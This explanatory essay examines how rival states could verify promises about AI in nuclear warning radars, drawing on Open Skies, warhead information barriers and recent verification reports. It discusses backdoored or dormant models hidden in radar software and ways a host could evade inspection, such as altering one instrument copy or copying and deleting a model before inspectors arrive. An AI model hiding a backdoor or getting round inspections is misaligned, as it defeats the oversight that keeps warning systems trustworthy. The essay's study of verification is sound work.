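A system that tolerates corrupted parts can also hide them. If three sound sensors keep outvoting two corrupted ones, the warning centre will continue to produce correct tracks, and its staff may see no reason to investigate. Yet a third corrupted sensor could change the result. The owner should therefore record every outvoted reading and look for its cause, even when the final result was right.

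Dormant programs would not appear in those records, so agreement between sensors does not rule them out. Five sensors could agree for ten years while two of them, or all five, contained a backdoor that nobody had triggered.

An owner might accept this uncertainty about one radar if other sensors could expose a false or missing track. A rival checking a promise that the radar contains no undeclared AI would learn almost nothing from the same comparison, because an undeclared model could work correctly and never make the sensors disagree. The owner also controls all five sensors and could make their reports match, so the rival would need to inspect the equipment.

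## Inspection between rival states

What a rival would need to inspect depends on which promise it wants to check. Two nuclear states might make any of these promises about AI:

- we use no AI in a named function of our own systems, such as sending an attack alert
- humans control our decisions about nuclear weapons
- we have planted nothing in your systems

### Three promises and the evidence for them

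A promise to keep AI out of a named function is the easiest to verify, because inspectors know where to look. The two states would have to agree on a definition of AI and a list of the equipment that performs the function. Inspectors could then examine that equipment and trace its instructions, as in Mittelsteadt's verification zones, while the rest of the site stayed closed.

Verifying a promise of human control requires checking people as well as machines. Inspectors could confirm that an order cannot leave a command centre until an officer turns a key, but not whether the officer thought about the order or just accepted a computer's recommendation. Drills would give better evidence. If examiners fed 100 false warnings into a drill and the officers approved 98 of them, that would suggest the officers had very little control in practice. But a host could rehearse its officers beforehand,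 and few governments would show a rival how they handle a real warning.

If state A promises that it has planted no programs in state B's radars, any implant would be in B's equipment, so inspecting A's equipment would not find it. B can search its own radars with the methods of owner assurance, but finding nothing proves little, and B can rarely tell from an implant who put it there. To prove its innocence, A would have to open its intelligence agencies' files, which would expose its other operations.

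A promise not to plant programs in a rival's systems is close to a promise not to spy, which states have been unwilling to make. An intruder who can copy a radar's tracks can often alter them too, so a state that finds an implant cannot safely treat it as mere espionage. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets through computer networks for commercial gain, but the agreement did not cover spying for national security. The same year, a United Nations expert group recommended that states try to prevent "harmful hidden functions" in computer products. The recommendation is voluntary and has no means of verification.

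Arms control treaties protect some kinds of spying. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START allowed each side to watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade interference with them. Some proposals for checking AI agreements also rely on cyber intelligence, so a state that gave up all cyber intrusions would lose one way of checking whether its rival kept its other promises.

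A narrower promise might be more acceptable. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested that nuclear powers agree not to intrude into each other's nuclear command systems. But many of these systems also carry ordinary military traffic, so a state that kept the promise would also lose intelligence about conventional forces.

### How Open Skies states checked each other's cameras

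Under the Treaty on Open Skies, which came into force in 2002, member states flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photographed it. A state that allowed these flights wanted to be sure the cameras recorded no more than the treaty permitted. The treaty limited ordinary cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck.

Before an aircraft could join the flights, its owner gave the other members technical details of its sensors. Experts from those states then examined the aircraft on the ground and studied pictures that its cameras took of striped test targets. The sharpness of the stripes determined how low the aircraft could fly. Roughly,

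lowest permitted height = test height × 30 cm ÷ resolution in the test

An aircraft carrying a camera with a resolution of 20 centimetres from 2,000 metres would have to stay above 3,000 metres. The observed country could inspect the aircraft again before each flight and received a copy of the pictures.

Digital cameras made certification under the Open Skies Treaty more contentious, because software can sharpen or combine pictures after a flight. When Russia asked to use digital cameras over the United States in 2016, General Vincent Stewart, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, warned Congress about how much Russia could learn from the additional data and later processing. The State Department replied that the same resolution limit applied and that the flights added little to what Russia could already see. In September 2018 the American delegation refused to certify the digital cameras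 on another Russian aircraft, then signed later that month. The United States left the treaty in 2020, mainly over Russian restrictions on flights rather than the cameras, and Russia left in 2021.

Open Skies shows that rivals can certify an instrument together, even one with software that some of them distrust. This was possible because the treaty limited a physical quantity that they could measure from outside the camera. No comparable test would reveal a dormant model in a radar's computers. An Open Skies certificate also covered only the equipment the experts had tested. An agreement on AI would need a similar rule for software updates, which happen much more often than camera changes.

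### Measuring a warhead without seeing the measurement

Inspecting a nuclear warhead is harder, because the measurement is secret. A detector beside a warhead records gamma rays, whose energies reveal what the warhead contains and something about its design. Inspectors need only enough information to confirm the object is what the host claims.

An information barrier is a device that analyses the secret data and displays only the conclusion. Between 1996 and 2002, experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on one for plutonium from weapons. A computer inside a shielded enclosure would calculate the ratio of two forms of plutonium and compare it with a limit:

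pass if plutonium-240 ÷ plutonium-239 is below 0.1

A low ratio is typical of plutonium made for weapons. Another test would check that the object contained at least an agreed mass. The inspectors would see only a green or red light for each result. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors, using a real weapon component. No treaty has put one into routine use.

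Inspectors could in principle test an AI model in a similar way. The host would load the radar's declared classifier into a sealed computer, which would run 1,000 agreed tests and use a single light to show the overall result. A rival could learn which echoes fool the radar from separate results for each test, but would learn very little from one result for the whole set.

The comparison with warheads is weaker when it comes to interpreting the light, because scientists know which plutonium ratio to expect, but there is no agreed measurement for a backdoor. A green light would mean only that the model passed the tests it was given. After a red light, the inspectors could not tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake without seeing the data that the barrier was meant to hide.

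### An instrument that both sides can trust

The host worries that a sealed instrument will record the host's secrets, while the inspectors worry that it will indicate compliance whatever it measures. Each side would like to examine the instrument alone, but neither would trust it after the other had done so. The host also will not let the instrument leave after the measurement, because its memory might contain secrets.

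Designers can get round this with random selection. Suppose the two sides agree on a design and the host supplies ten identical instruments. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement, and it stays in the host's country for good. They take the other nine home and dismantle them. If the host had altered two or more, at least one altered instrument would be among the nine. The host's best chance is therefore to alter exactly one and hope that the inspectors pick it:

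chance of cheating undetected = 1 ÷ number of instruments

With ten instruments the chance is 10%. The host is protected too, because the inspectors never have the chosen instrument to themselves.

The calculation assumes that the inspectors recognise any alteration when they take an instrument apart. They could miss a small hardware trojan, especially if it was in a chip common to all ten instruments, because they would then find no differences between the copies.

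Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University tried to make such trojans less likely by using old chips. In 2019 they described a prototype information barrier built around the 6502, a processor that went on sale in 1975 and later ran the Apple II home computer. It has about 3,500 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and enthusiasts have mapped its circuits from photographs. Nobody in 1975 could have known that the chip might be used to inspect warheads, so nobody had a reason to hide a trojan in it for that purpose. Both sides can also buy old chips from many sellers.

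Old chips still need inspecting, because a seller could pass off a recent copy as an original. The instrument's memory and detector need checking too. The 6502 is also very slow. If it hashed 1,000 bytes per second, it would take about eight minutes to check a half-megabyte radar classifier, but more than a year to check a 35-gigabyte language model. An instrument simple enough for both sides to trust could therefore check small programs at the radar site, but not a large model in the fusion centre.

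### Proposals for AI agreements

Recent proposals for AI agreements apply some of these ideas to data centres, where companies train and run the largest models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes installing special monitoring hardware in data centres. It also proposes that rival states build a data centre that both have checked and that, much like an information barrier, can analyse sensitive data without revealing them.

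Harack and his co-authors deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that armed forces will use AI for secret purposes and that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres. They still think that a few years of serious work could make rules for data centres verifiable. They are much less hopeful about rules for AI in weapons, rating verification as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. They worry most about equipment that is both mobile and militarily sensitive. A large warning radar is as sensitive as a weapon, but it stays in one place, so inspectors would know where to find it.

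Harack and colleagues' optimism about verification at data centres depends on specialised chips. They argue that states can control physical chips more easily than data or algorithms, and that large-scale AI will continue to need specialised chips. But counting these chips would not reveal a small AI model in a radar.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into six layers, three that rely on technology and three that rely on people. Each layer could provide evidence without the others. The scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would check that declared work followed the rules and that nobody was running a large undeclared project. The following table applies the scheme to the invented radar site, although the scheme was not designed for that kind of system.

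| Layer | Use in a data centre | Use at the radar site |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record what work they have done | Small models do not need AI chips, and many older units lack such features |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | A small model can fit on one chip, and a tap could expose the radar's secrets |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare power use with declared work | A 60-watt device would not stand out at a 500-kilowatt site |
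| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Still useful, but very few people might know |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Still useful if the host agrees |
| Intelligence | Agencies look for secret projects | Still useful, and needs no consent |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work.

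Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered restrictions on AI research, which can be done on a much smaller scale than a data-centre project. His paper supports proposals to halt the development of superintelligence. He cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading language models required less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Of the 28 methods he lists, he thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the most effective against secret projects. Inspectors looking for a model hidden in a radar would depend even more on people who knew about it.

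### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows both the value and the limits of relying on insiders. The programme employed tens of thousands of people in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Western governments understood its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

Hiding an AI model in a radar system would involve far fewer people than a large secret programme, so it would be less likely to leak. Suppose each person who knew about a violation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. A programme of 10,000 people would almost certainly leak within a year, while a team of ten would have only about a 10% chance of leaking in ten years.

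Scher suggests encouraging whistleblowers with rewards and with asylum for their families. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests that at least five employees from different departments regularly sign statements that they know of no violation. This costs little, but he expects it to fail against a highly competent cheat.

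The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for interviews by giving inspectors the right to question a facility's staff. At the radar site, inspectors could ask technicians separately about recent repairs and compare the answers. Scher suggests that an interviewee's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but its presence could also frighten an honest technician into silence. Lie detectors would not solve this, because scientists have not shown that they work reliably for screening.

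Intelligence agencies can work without the host state's permission, and may hear of a secret order that no inspector would see. They can also be badly wrong. Scher cites a 2004 British inquiry as a guide to how states have looked for secret weapons programmes. That inquiry was held after searchers failed to find the chemical and biological weapons that Britain had believed Iraq possessed.

### Managed access

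The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows a member to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

The host can still protect its secrets through managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let the inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter. These measures would suit the closed parts of the radar site, where a screen might reveal how the radar recognises missiles. But inspectors looking for AI may need to examine the computers, unlike inspectors looking for a nerve agent.

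The host can also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime, which makes it harder to remove a store of chemicals, but a technician inside could still save a copy of a model elsewhere in half a minute and then delete the original.

Some methods for overseeing AI companies would probably be unacceptable at a warning site. Scher, for example, proposes permanent auditors, modeled on the American inspectors who have worked full-time at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. A state would be unlikely to let a rival's inspectors work permanently at a radar site built to detect that rival's missiles.

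### Can verification be built?

Fujimoto and Benz think that arms control is unprepared for military AI. States have no computer system they would all trust to make sensitive measurements, and nobody can verify that an advanced model will not make a decision that starts a catastrophic war. AI may also change considerably while diplomats are still negotiating, and private companies lead its development. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal limits and that states could begin with confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about their military AI.

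This disagreement is narrower than it appears because Baker and colleagues discuss huge computing projects, while Fujimoto and Benz discuss AI inside military equipment. Harack and colleagues are hopeful about verification in data centres, but agree that verifying detailed rules for AI in weapons would be extremely difficult.

Both sides also see promise in measuring computing power. Fujimoto and Benz propose research into whether limiting it could reduce the risks of military AI. They hypothesize that computing power and risk are more closely linked in military AI than in AI generally. Even if that is true for autonomous weapons, such limits would not help much with warning radars, where a very small model could do the damage.

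Those who doubt that a general ban on AI in warning systems could be verified have the better case. A rule about one function has better prospects, because inspectors can limit their search to a few units and use methods developed for warheads, but it would restrict much less.

### Diplomacy in 2026

No treaty in force gives a rival the right to search a warning radar for AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, but these stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

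President Donald Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, while China has just over 600 and wants the other two to make large cuts first. The three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised talks on nuclear risks but set no date, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

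The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi remains the clearest American–Chinese commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, but it includes no means of verification. The two countries resumed talks on AI in September 2026, at first as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they agreed at a summit later that month to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

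Trump and Xi also discussed military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" would begin without a human. The second version would leave many smaller decisions to machines.

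Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. By late November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

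These promises of human control do not keep AI out of any named part of a warning system or mention planted programs. The incident channel might still help a state that found a suspicious program in one of its radars, because it could ask its rival for an explanation before accusing it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Another analyst, Paul Triolo, points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. A state that received a denial through the channel would have no way to check it.

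### One inspection of the radar site

Suppose two rivals nevertheless adopt the earlier rule that no AI at the hypothetical radar site may send an attack alert to national command or change the software of other equipment. The host offers to open 20 of the 200 units, 15 in the link and five in the fusion centre. Four inspectors visit for three days.

On the first day, the inspectors compare the 20 units with the host's list and follow every cable that enters the open area. Each cable from a closed unit has to end at a checkpoint. The host covers the screens in any room the inspectors have to cross.

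On the second day, the inspectors examine the equipment. The host has brought three identical copies of each open unit, except for the two that encrypt and decrypt the radar's tracks, which it refuses to hand over. The inspectors treat those two as closed. Both handle the tracks before the tracks reach the checkpoint, so a model inside either one could falsify a track but not send an alert.

For each of the other 18 units, the inspectors choose one copy at random for the host to install and take the other two home to dismantle. If the host altered one copy of a unit, it would have a one-in-three chance of getting that copy into the radar undetected. Ten copies of each unit would reduce this to one in ten, but the host would have to supply 180 copies instead of 54. Finally, a jointly approved instrument hashes the software in the installed units and shows a green light if the software matches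 the version that both sides have reviewed.

On the third day the host connects the alert line to a test receiver and simulates a large attack. The inspectors confirm that no alert goes out until an officer turns the switch. They then interview six technicians separately, with an official from the host's government in the room.

If the inspectors find nothing wrong and the dismantled copies are clean, they can report that they found no way for AI to send an alert from this site during their visit. They would not know whether any of the 182 closed units contained AI, or whether the tracks on the officer's screen were accurate. Nor could they learn from the drill whether the officer would question a false warning in a real crisis. The host could install different software after they left, although seals and surprise visits would make this riskier. It might also have an undeclared radar or alert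 route.

The host would learn nothing about planted programs either. If the inspectors' government had hidden one in the tracking computers years earlier, it would be in the part of the site that the host had asked the inspectors not to examine.
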